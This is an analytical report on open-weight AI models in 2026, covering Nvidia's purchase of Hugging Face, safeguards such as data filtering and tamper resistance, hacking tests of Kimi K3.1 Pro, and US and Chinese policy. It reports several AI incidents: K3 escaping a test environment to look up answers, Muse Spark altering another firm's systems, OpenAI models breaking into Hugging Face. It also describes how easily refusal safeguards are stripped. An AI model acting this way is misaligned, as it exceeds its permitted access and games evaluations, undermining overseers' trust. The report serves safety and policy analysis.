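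### A few suppliers of open models

Hugging Face hosts millions of models, but only a handful of companies make models close to the frontier. In November Lambert thought Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, was the best Western open-weight model in some time, but far behind Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. He quotes the analyst Dylan Patel, who blamed a shortage of talent more than a shortage of money, since most of the best researchers work at four large American laboratories. Patel also pointed out that some of those laboratories had spent more than the Chinese developers and still fallen behind them.

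Users of open models therefore depend on a few developers for the next version, much as users of closed models do, but they can keep running the models they have downloaded until those become outdated.

Another problem is shared flaws, which Kapoor and colleagues warned about in 2024. Many open models are adapted from someone else's, and a fault in the original can pass to every model adapted from it. Adapting a model may happen to remove the fault or make attacks that exploit it less reliable. Otherwise, each person who adapted the model has to learn about the fault and fix their own copy.

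The places where people find and run open models are concentrated too. The July intruders gained administrator-level access to parts of the systems of the most important one, Hugging Face. The company found no evidence that they had altered any public model, and it verified that the software it distributes was clean. If the intruders had replaced a popular model with a tampered one, a very large number of users might have downloaded it before anyone noticed. People running copies they already had would have been safe, so Hugging Face is mainly a point of failure for distribution.

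### Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face

Less than two months after the break-in, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders, and up to $1 billion in Nvidia shares would go to employees to encourage them to stay. Fortune (2026) put Hugging Face's revenue at roughly $150 million a year, so the price was more than 80 times annual revenue. Nvidia presumably values the site for more than its current earnings, because open models bring it more buyers for its chips.

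In 2025 Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, reportedly because it did not want one dominant investor. But in the summer of 2026 Delangue approached Nvidia himself. He told CNBC that open-source AI had reached a point where it "needed more resources, more scale, more visibility", according to Euronews (2026). The company was close to making a profit, so he does not seem to have sold in desperation. He appears to have come to see a lack of money as a greater danger to open-source AI than a powerful owner.

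Nvidia's rivals have more reason to worry about the sale. SiliconANGLE reported that three of them, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, had invested in Hugging Face and will receive some of the proceeds. But they lose a neutral place where developers could find models for any make of chip. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) raised the possibility that Nvidia will steer developers towards its own products. Even if it does not, it will be able to see which models and datasets are becoming popular before its competitors can. There was a similar acquisition in the open-model business shortly before the deal, when the payments company Stripe bought the marketplace OpenRouter for more than $7 billion.

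In response, Nvidia committed in a filing with the US securities regulator to keep the site open to the whole industry, let users upload and download what they choose, and continue support for other chipmakers' products, according to Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026). Huang also promised that nobody would have to use Nvidia's computing power, but that promise is not in the filing. The commitments are useful, but broad enough that Nvidia could keep all of them and still make its own chips the easiest choice.

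On November 12 Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned, effective immediately, and that Colette Kress, the finance chief, would take over temporarily. Delangue called it a really sad day and said Hugging Face would fight for open-source AI harder than ever, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026). Lambert thought Huang had given open models money and political protection, and expected much of the money to disappear as Nvidia focused on serving its customers. The Financial Times, as summarised in Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), said his departure could strengthen the closed companies.

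Lambert may be too pessimistic about funding because, as he acknowledges, Nvidia still has the same commercial reasons to support open models. On November 17 Kress told investors that the company remained committed to open models and would expand Hugging Face's platform, according to IT168's *英伟达最新表态：黄仁勋辞职后，开源AI的策略不变* (2026). Still, people who had promoted open weights to avoid dependence on a few companies spent that week wondering what Nvidia's next chief executive would do. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, and nobody can test its promises about the site before then.

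## 2025 to December 2026: how far released weights can be made safe

The displacement argument is alarming only if open-weight models are much harder to control than the closed models people leave. Developers cannot control copies of a model once they release its weights, but they can try to build safeguards into the weights beforehand. By late 2026, researchers had made some progress on safeguards against misuse for biological weapons and much less on safeguards against misuse for hacking.

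### What a developer gives up on release

Casper and colleagues point out that a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer enforce the filters and customer rules that protect a closed model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If a company had published the weights of such a model, anyone who downloaded them could have used the model without the safeguards that depended on the company running it.

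Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which makes the open-weight GLM models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, they write that the developer of an open-weight model loses sight of how people use it and cannot reliably label the text and images it produces. A closed provider can add a hidden mark as its service produces each answer, but people can run a downloaded model without that step. Tse and colleagues conclude that test results should trigger precautions sooner for an open-weight model than for a closed one. They leave out the risk of a model escaping human control because they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases it.

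After release, the main protection left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which outsiders can often remove easily. Some open-weight models refuse little to begin with. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports that safeguards barely hindered the institute's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro refused some tasks, but the testers easily got past the refusals. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 would help develop working cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with.

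To find out what a published model might do, a developer therefore has to test altered versions of it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss in 2025. The company delayed the release, trained the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Other people have since made hundreds of versions without safeguards. This was the right kind of test, but OpenAI set its own standard and nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. DeepSeek and Alibaba soon published models of similar ability without comparable test results. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

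### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter material about a dangerous subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The safeguard then doesn't depend on refusals, which others can remove. Filtering is done before pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, because language models acquire most of their knowledge in that stage and developers find it hard to remove later.

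Kyle O'Brien, who co-wrote the review, led an experiment on this. His team used a multi-stage filter to remove text about biological threats, trained models on what remained, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The models had much less knowledge of the subject, and this effect lasted through thousands of steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment to the weights. Other protections, which developers add after pretraining, have usually failed within dozens of steps.

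The filter also removed many harmless documents, which could matter to a company that wants biologists as customers. A more serious weakness was that a filtered model could answer a dangerous question when the researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. Many AI systems can now search the web, and whoever runs an open-weight model can switch off any safeguard on the search. Human experts search their own field better than beginners do, so a model that knows nothing about a subject might still be less useful, even with web search. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models.

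Another team found that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, and developers publish too little about what they remove for outsiders to work out why. Filtering seems to work best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does little to prevent toxic language or remove narrow scientific topics. Large models may also infer dangerous knowledge from harmless text, and a developer may discover this only at the end of a long and expensive training run.

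Hacking is a particularly difficult case because a model needs much of the same knowledge to attack software as to write and repair it. A company could sell a general assistant that knows little virology, but few customers would want one that is bad at code. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit an ability so closely tied to a useful one.

### Making models resist later tampering

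Other researchers try to protect a model after pretraining. They may train it to "unlearn" a subject, or simulate attempts to alter it during training. To test the protection, researchers fine-tune the model on harmful material and measure how much training it takes to restore the suppressed ability.

Researchers who propose these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other teams have attacked them, even the best have lasted only several hundred training steps. A step usually uses several examples, so the gap between these figures is smaller than it appears. At 32 examples a step, for instance, 10,000 examples take about 300 steps. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. A model that resists one kind of tampering can also fail against another.

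Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack with thousands of steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Attackers might have more trouble finding suitable training material, though nobody knows how much this would slow them down. Only one attacker has to succeed, because if someone spends $50 to break a defence and uploads the altered model, everyone else can get it for free.

Some researchers have instead tried to train models on false information about dangerous procedures. So far the models do not reliably apply the false information in new situations, and the training can affect their answers on other subjects.

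### Modular training and partial release

In his July reply to the industry letter, Dario Amodei mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in separable modules. The idea is to steer what a model learns about a dangerous subject into one part of the network, which the developer can remove before publishing the rest. The developer could keep the complete model for approved users, such as vaccine researchers, without paying to train two models.

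A modular model would avoid one drawback of filtering, which removes the knowledge for everyone. But it would have to pass the same tests as a filtered model. Some dangerous knowledge might end up in the published part, other people might restore the rest by fine-tuning, and the model might still be able to use a textbook someone gave it. Separating the modules also looks harder for hacking than for biology, for the same reason that filtering does.

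Developers could also publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on their own servers, so that nobody could run the model without their help. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing portions, and constantly exchanging data with the servers makes the model slower. Developers could instead encrypt the model so that users need their help to run it, but this is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

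Casper and colleagues see these methods as temporary stages before a full release, when a developer could watch for misuse and still change its plans. Anyone who values open weights because no company can switch them off would object to making these stages permanent.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried removing data from the training of a model close to the frontier. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company had noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot had not intended to teach it hacking; the ability came from security material in its general training data and from security tasks in its reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. For the open release, Moonshot removed security-related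 data from both stages and kept ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect of the removals by testing the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. A version trained without the removals solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the original K3 solved 33.3%.

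The removals doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But they cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 had. Moonshot was building on K3, which had already been pretrained, whereas O'Brien's team filtered the data from the start, so this was not a full test of filtering. The two scores also don't measure how much fine-tuning it would take to recover the lost 9.5 points.

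Moonshot said it did not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash also scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, at 85.7%, which is a fair argument that releasing K3.1 Pro added little risk. The comparison with closed models is weaker, because people cannot misuse a closed model as freely as one whose weights they can download.

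On December 8 the UK institute published an independent test, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026), which used simulated company networks that were better defended than those in its earlier tests. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed a full attack on a small network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version, which Mythos 5 narrowly failed to complete. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models had.

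The two models made too few attempts for the small differences between them to mean much. The results show that an open-weight model had roughly caught up, within about five months, with a closed model that Anthropic gives only to approved partners. The networks had no human defenders, so this is not evidence that either model could break into a well-protected company. K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks, and the testers did not have to alter it. Moonshot deserves credit for publishing its comparison, but removing the data did not keep abilities like those of Mythos 5 out of the public version.

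### How closed models fail

Defenders of open weights reply that keeping models closed does not contain dangerous abilities either. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 that spies had run a large hacking campaign almost entirely with AI. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the AI was Anthropic's own closed model, Claude, and that it did 80–90% of the work. In 2026 an unauthorised group got into Mythos, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. These incidents show that closed control does not prevent serious misuse or accidents.

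It does make them easier to reverse, as Anthropic's withdrawal and repair of Fable 5 showed. Stolen weights, like published ones, could not be recalled, although fewer people would have them unless the thief published them.

Misuse of an open-weight model can also be cheaper. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attack on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On shorter tasks that V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 always solved, V4-Pro cost 28 cents and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. An attacker can run a cheaper model many more times for the same money, which can make up for some of the model's lack of skill.

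Tse and colleagues argue that the danger from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers, because running and altering such models takes a lot of hardware and expertise. This may understate the danger from attackers with fewer resources, since AISI spent only about $42 on each successful attack with K3.1 Pro, and attackers can rent computing power. Renting carries some risk of discovery because a host can keep logs, so the attackers who are hardest to detect are still those who can afford their own machines.

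Anthropic could discover the spying campaign because the attackers were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, the victims might have found traces of the intrusion, but no AI company would have had records of the attackers' instructions.

### Recorded harm from open models

The clearest evidence of harm concerns images. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. This supports the earlier finding by Kapoor and colleagues that open models add considerable risk of nonconsensual sexual images. Both harms have already happened, and people can cause them with small models on ordinary computers.

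The evidence on text models is weaker. People have trained versions of open-weight models for malicious tasks. But the number of models with their safeguards removed is a poor measure of crime, because many people who download one may just dislike refusals. Accidents happen with open models too. In August, K3 broke out of a test environment and looked up the answers online, much as OpenAI's models had tried to do a month earlier.

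Companies that run closed models can see and report misuse, but nobody has equivalent records for an open-weight model running on a private machine. Public case counts will therefore miss more misuse of open models than of closed ones, by an unknown amount. The best-documented hacking campaign used a closed model, but that does not mean attackers prefer closed models.

Concern about biological weapons comes mainly from tests. AISI found that leading models now outperform people with doctorates at answering open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. This is good evidence that a model could help someone who already has a laboratory and some training, but weaker evidence that it could help a beginner who has neither.

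### Harms that allow time to respond

How much the missing safeguards matter also depends on what society can do after the first serious misuse. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander, who has long written about extreme risks from AI, argues that the public hates preparing for disasters but reacts strongly once one begins. He concludes that people who worry about AI should use their limited political influence to push for early action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

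He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI meets this test because a clever enough system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win. He thinks hacking does not meet it because, although criminals might use open-weight models to cause billions of dollars in damage, he expects the government to ban such models long before the internet collapses, unless defenders with their own AI solve the problem first.

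Alexander finds bioterrorism more frightening but reaches the same conclusion. Most biological attacks by terrorists and other private groups have killed nobody, and the usual agents, such as anthrax and ricin, do not spread from person to person. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that even an attack that killed two people would bring a ban. The strongest objection he raises to his own argument is that attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so perhaps nobody would try one in the short time between the two stages. He thinks it more likely that AI would also make attempts more frequent and that hacking would alarm the public first.

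He remains neutral about open weights, partly because he thinks people would be freer if they owned their AI than if they rented it on a company's terms. He also doubts that a campaign for an early ban could succeed.

Alexander's argument works fairly well for hacking. Companies can repair software, change passwords and restore systems from backups, and AISI regards the months by which open models trail closed ones as time to prepare. His argument works less well for biology. A ban after the first attack would stop new releases but would not recall weights already released, so the response would have to rely on other measures, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A contagious disease might also do enormous harm in the first successful attack, and it is the case least like the anthrax letters that Alexander discusses. AI also does not always improve in small steps. Two closed models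 released in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever measured. A similar jump in biology could eliminate the small warning he is counting on.

### One value of r for hacking, another for biology

All this affects *r*, the ratio of the harm displaced use does to the harm it did before. A closed provider stops some attempts at misuse, and an open-weight model may be less helpful to the people who move to it. If harm depends only on these two things, *r* is the open model's usefulness relative to the closed model's, divided by the share of misuse attempts the closed provider fails to stop. The numbers below are invented.

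| Misuse | Attempts the closed provider stops | Open model's usefulness compared with the closed one | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, weaker open model | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Hacking, equal open model | 50% | 100% | 2 |
| Biology, unfiltered open model | 95% | 100% | 20 |
| Biology, filtered open model | 95% | 10% | 2 |

For hacking, *r* depends a lot on timing and which model the government restricts. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with closed models, and its estimate is close to AISI's July figure of 4 to 7 months. In July, someone who switched from the best American model to K3 would have lost considerable ability. By December, someone who switched from Mythos 5 to K3.1 Pro would lose very little, although someone who lost access to OpenAI's newest model would still lose more. Lower prices and the absence of monitoring raise *r*. Good defences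 reduce the harm from both kinds of model, so they may leave *r* unchanged but make it matter less.

For biology, closed providers may stop a much larger share of attempts, because they can block whole subjects that few customers need. Releasing the weights removes that protection and raises *r* sharply, but data filtering can offset much of the rise if the model cannot look up the missing information. Filtering is therefore more useful here than it was in K3.1 Pro.

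Using a single *r* for both hacking and biology would also obscure a large difference in the scale of harm. If *r* is 2 for hacking, there might be twice as many thefts and interrupted services, many of which companies can repair. If it is 2 for biology, a very unlikely epidemic might become twice as likely, and Amodei argued that defences could take years to arrive. Fable 5 could be misused in both fields, so an order withdrawing a model like it might reduce the expected harm in one and increase it in the other.

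## August to December 2026: Washington and Beijing turn to open models

By August the supporters of open-weight models had persuaded the White House not to ban the Chinese ones for the time being. They had not settled what a government should do about an open model that turned out to be dangerous. Over the next four months Washington mostly left open models alone, and Beijing issued the more detailed rules.

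### The American review leaves open models out

The Trump administration set up a voluntary programme that summer to review the most capable new models, and published little about it. In August, MacCarthy (2026) reported in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the programme apparently excluded open-weight models, both American and Chinese. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, partly credited a campaign by Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. He agreed with them that a ban was a terrible idea, but thought they had gone too far by also winning an exemption from safety review.

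The exemption could have odd results for Meta. During a hacking test, a mistake by the outside company running it gave Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and the model altered another firm's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on August 5, about four weeks after it began selling access to the model. It planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the policy MacCarthy describes, the government would review that version if it were closed but not if it were open, even though Meta could never withdraw the weights after publishing them.

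On September 29, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

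These commitments concern how a company runs itself, so they could cover an open model made by one of the six. An auditor could ask, for instance, whether OpenAI had tested altered versions of a model before publishing the weights. But the six do not include Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which make many of the strongest open models, or smaller American developers such as Reflection. Unless the January standards set a specific test for publishing weights, the Accord will probably change little for open models.

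By early December there was no public sign of a federal order restricting Americans' use of Chinese open-weight models. The July threats of sanctions may have discouraged their use anyway, which is roughly the method Dean Ball had predicted that month. A bank that avoids Kimi because of the threats leaves no official record.

### Lambert's forecast with five weeks left

Nathan Lambert forecast that the United States would ban or indefinitely delay stronger open-weight models within six months, a period that ends on January 12. Neither had happened by early December. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July and of the stronger K3.1 Pro in November, and Americans could download both.

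He was right that open models would soon pass his threshold and that officials wanted to act. His prediction that they would loosen limits on open models more slowly than on closed ones has been the least accurate, because the government's review apparently left out open models.

If the July campaign for open models changed the outcome, the forecast may have been a reasonable estimate of what would have happened without it. Xi Jinping's September visit also gave officials a diplomatic reason to wait. A ban by January 12 now looks unlikely, but a serious incident could still lead to one quickly, since the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 only three days after its release.

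### Whether to test open models

MacCarthy wants every sufficiently risky model to go through the same review, whether or not its developer publishes the weights. He would have Congress make the review permanent and mandatory, and would ban models that fail. He argues that publishing weights is a business decision, and that a model's ordinary use carries foreseeable risks either way. K3 escaped from a test environment much as closed models had.

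Critics usually object that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because people can remove them. MacCarthy cites a case in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy replies that people can defeat a closed model's safeguards too, by distilling or fine-tuning it.

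This reply is fairly weak. Distilling a closed model takes a great many requests to its owner and usually produces a worse imitation. Closed models are fine-tuned on the owner's servers, where the owner can check the training material and refuse the job. A better reply is that reviewers can remove a model's safeguards before testing what it can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the model still cannot give useful help with a virus, it is safe in that respect whatever people do to it.

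The second objection, which Lambert and Amodei raised in July, is that a US ban would stop only the people who obey it. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. He points out that governments also prohibit copyright infringement and child abuse images, although some people break those laws. Most people who want a banned model would have to get it from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud service such as Amazon's, and American law can reach both.

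The comparison with guns overlooks copying. Confiscating a gun leaves one fewer, but deleting one copy of a model changes almost nothing. Copyright is a closer comparison but a less encouraging one, because anyone determined to find a pirated film usually can. MacCarthy accepts that a ban would drive dangerous models underground, alongside stolen credit cards and hacking tools. Ordinary businesses would avoid such a market, but criminals who already shop there would not. A ban might still deter careless or lazy offenders, of whom there may be many, but it would do much less to stop the skilled attackers who worry governments most.

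MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China to deal with foreign hosts. He thinks the two governments can work together where their common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical", as they already do against online scam centres. He would also make passing the review a condition of selling any model in the United States. He argues that exempting open models removes a reason for Chinese developers to submit to testing. This seems the strongest part of his case, because it relies on something Chinese companies want. But it works only on companies that hope to earn money from American customers, not on those content to give their weights away.

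### Where a control could still work

Export controls raise a similar problem about timing. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that they can still reduce the risks of open weights if a government applies them at the right points. Four points in a model's life cycle are obvious candidates.

| Stage | What a government could restrict | What would escape |
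|---|---|---|
| Before training | Sales of advanced chips | Smuggled chips, rented computing power and chips made elsewhere |
| During training | Mass collection of a closed model's answers for distillation | Accounts that the provider cannot identify in time |
| Before publication | Release of the weights | Developers outside the government's jurisdiction |
| After publication | Hosting and download sites | Foreign hosts and private copies |

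The third stage would be the most effective point to intervene if the developer were American, because the government could act before any copy left the company. For a Chinese model, the United States can act only at the other three stages. It has acted at the first for years, and both Anthropic and the White House want action at the second. The industry letter's signatories mostly object to action at the fourth.

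Truth on the Market called for the government to abandon export controls that miss their aims and cause serious side effects, and to pay more attention to the firms that provide access to models. It also favored keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. MacCarthy was much more supportive of regulation but also looked to the companies that host models. This leaves some room for agreement, since a host can investigate a suspicious customer without cutting off everyone else.

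*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could enforce it, and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. Whether a ban could be enforced depends heavily on what it forbids. A government could fairly easily stop American cloud companies from offering K3. It could also stop public companies and federal contractors from using it, since they keep records and fear penalties. A ban on possessing the weights would be nearly impossible to enforce, because the files fit on a single ordinary hard drive.

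Most people who have K3's files, however, would need to rent hardware to run it, and a ban on hosting would at least make that harder. For a model small enough to run on a laptop, enforcement would mean inspecting private machines, as Jeremy Howard warned in 2023. A ban would therefore work best on the largest models. This strengthens the case for a ban, since the largest models are usually also the most capable, but people keep finding ways to fit similar abilities into smaller models.

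Lawfare complained that the public dispute had offered only two choices: treating open models as contraband or letting them compete freely. The proposals above show that there are many options between these. For example, a government could require tests without banning any models, or restrict hosting while still letting researchers download them.

### Licensing and free speech

Any American rule that requires permission to publish weights may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that a licensing system should include free-speech protections regardless.

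It is unclear whether the First Amendment protects publishing model weights, and there are respectable arguments on each side. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers publish weights partly for the same reason. But nobody can read a trillion weights the way a programmer reads source code and understand what the developer meant, and most people download weights to make a computer do something.

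American courts distrust rules that require people to get an official's permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, must go to court to keep a film off the screen, and must prove its case there. A licensing office for model weights built on these rules would have a fixed deadline and would have to persuade a judge to block a release.

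Such a system would answer much of the criticism of the June order against Anthropic, but it would also create a difficult choice about delays. If the deadline passes before testing is finished, the Freedman approach favours release, which is permanent. A court could extend the deadline briefly, but biological tests may take longer than judges would normally allow. A government worried about this could instead regulate hosting, which looks less like speech, though it would then be acting only after people have copies.

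### China's draft export controls

China's government can act before the models that matter most here are published, because Chinese companies make them. On October 16, the Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued notice No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 5 medicine and biotechnology, and 12 solar power. The public had until November 15 to comment.

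The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Across all three fields, the ministries would prohibit the export of 14 technologies and require a licence for the other 26. For example, they would prohibit exporting technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, but require a licence for technology that uses AI to help find software flaws, according to a ministry spokesperson's interview published as CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

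Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state-media account that comments on policy, describes some of the other entries. Officials would prohibit the export of large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data under Chinese law, and would restrict those trained on "important data", whatever the size of the model. They would also restrict the export of agents above a certain performance level and prohibit the export of those built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The list also includes the design of AI chips and the fast connections between chips in large clusters.

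One duty applied immediately. From October 16 until the final list takes effect, a company must register with the Commerce Ministry before it exports any listed technology, including exports it has already begun. It must register if it sells the technology to a foreign owner, licenses it for use abroad, or itself passes into foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. The company has to judge for itself whether the duty applies. When it registers, it reports the recipient, country, purpose and price. The spokesperson said registration was a way to learn about demand and guard against risks, and did not describe it as a request for permission.

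### How the draft treats open releases

A company needs a licence if restricted technology moves from China to another country. The spokesperson applied this rule to the common ways of offering a model abroad, as follows.

| Activity | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offering a restricted model through an API, app, website or online software service | No licence |
| Putting a small version on a user's own device | No licence |
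| Installing a restricted model on computers abroad | Licence |
| Installing it on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Publishing AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Sharing technology already public through open source or academic papers | No licence |

An automatic licence is meant to let a company go ahead almost as soon as it reports an export. The ministry said it wanted to encourage open source. Companies would also get automatic licences for joint research abroad and for having chips made there. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China promotes, would get further help.

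The draft has more in common with the Biden administration's 2025 rule on weights than with the June order on Fable 5. The draft and the 2025 rule both restrict private transfers of powerful models, leave ordinary online use unrestricted and treat publication more leniently. Both also give companies an incentive to publish a model rather than transfer it privately. Under the draft, a Chinese company would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers, but would get an automatic licence to publish the same model worldwide.

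The 2025 rule did not control published weights at all, whereas the Chinese draft still requires a company to report a new release. Beijing could later make the licence less automatic without writing a new system.

The interim registration duty is vaguer about open source. Publishing weights is not named among the cases that require registration, though an open-source licence does let people abroad use Chinese technology. Companies filling in the form are also asked who will receive the technology, which is hard to answer for files that anyone can download. Yuyuan Tantian reported on October 23 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, but it did not name the models.

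It is also unclear how the entries on hacking would apply to general models. Kimi K3.1 Pro is very good at exploiting software flaws, although Moonshot removed security material from its training. Officials could control almost any strong coding model if they treated that ability as restricted technology, but the entries would barely apply to open models if they covered only specialised hacking tools. Leading companies knew about the plans beforehand, which may have given Moonshot another reason to remove the material, but Moonshot gave a different one.

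### Which models are large enough

News reports quickly focused on a threshold of two trillion parameters. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reported that China would restrict exports of models above that size. Yuyuan Tantian listed three measures as examples: more than 10^26 computing operations, more than two trillion parameters, and ability among the top ten in the world. The notice contains none of these figures and leaves the technical details to an annex. Neither report explains whether a model must meet one test or all of them.

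The answer could decide whether the largest open models are covered at all. By the counting method in the 2025 US rule, a model that used all of its two trillion weights for every token would reach 10^26 operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens, a normal amount of training text. But many very large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. A model of K3's size that used 50 billion weights per token would need about 333 trillion tokens to reach the same limit, more than 20 times what DeepSeek used for the model behind R1.

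K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. 钛媒体's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里*, a Chinese trade article from August, puts Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion. If size alone triggers the control, new models like these would need a licence. If a model must also have used more than 10^26 operations in training, both might fall outside it.

A different problem with the top-ten test is that a company's legal position would depend on its competitors. A model might need a licence in March but not in April, if two rivals released something better in between. Somebody would also have to choose the ranking. The test would suit a government that wanted to keep control of the frontier as it moved, but it would make it hard for companies to plan releases.

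### Calm and alarmed readings

The idea that Beijing might stop open releases was not new. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that in July officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including ones the companies had not yet released. That same month, Xi told an audience in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source.

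In August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) warned against reading too much into that line. The second of Xi's four views on AI was about awareness of risk and keeping the technology secure and controllable. Chinese leaders have paired development with security for years, and a regulation on generative AI gives the two equal emphasis. Webster concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them. The October draft fits that conclusion, since it promises easy licences for open source but also creates the means to refuse them.

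Yuyuan Tantian, a state-media account, gave the calmest reading. It described the revision as routine, noted that China has changed the list several times since 2001, and contrasted it with American controls that treat countries differently. It quoted two Beijing lawyers who had taken part in discussions of earlier drafts. They said officials had adjusted the technical limits in response to companies' concerns, and that companies now wanted clearer guidance on how to comply. The account has an obvious interest in reassuring foreign customers, but the ministry's answers support most of its specific claims.

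Other observers were more worried. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* raised the worry as a question and linked it to AI sovereignty. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), wrote that the draft had stirred fears that Beijing would cut off access to models that people abroad had come to depend on. She thought this could hurt China's AI industry and would be even worse for the start-ups and research institutions that had chosen Chinese models as an alternative to Silicon Valley. She concluded that Beijing was making clear it could cut off access, but was not doing so.

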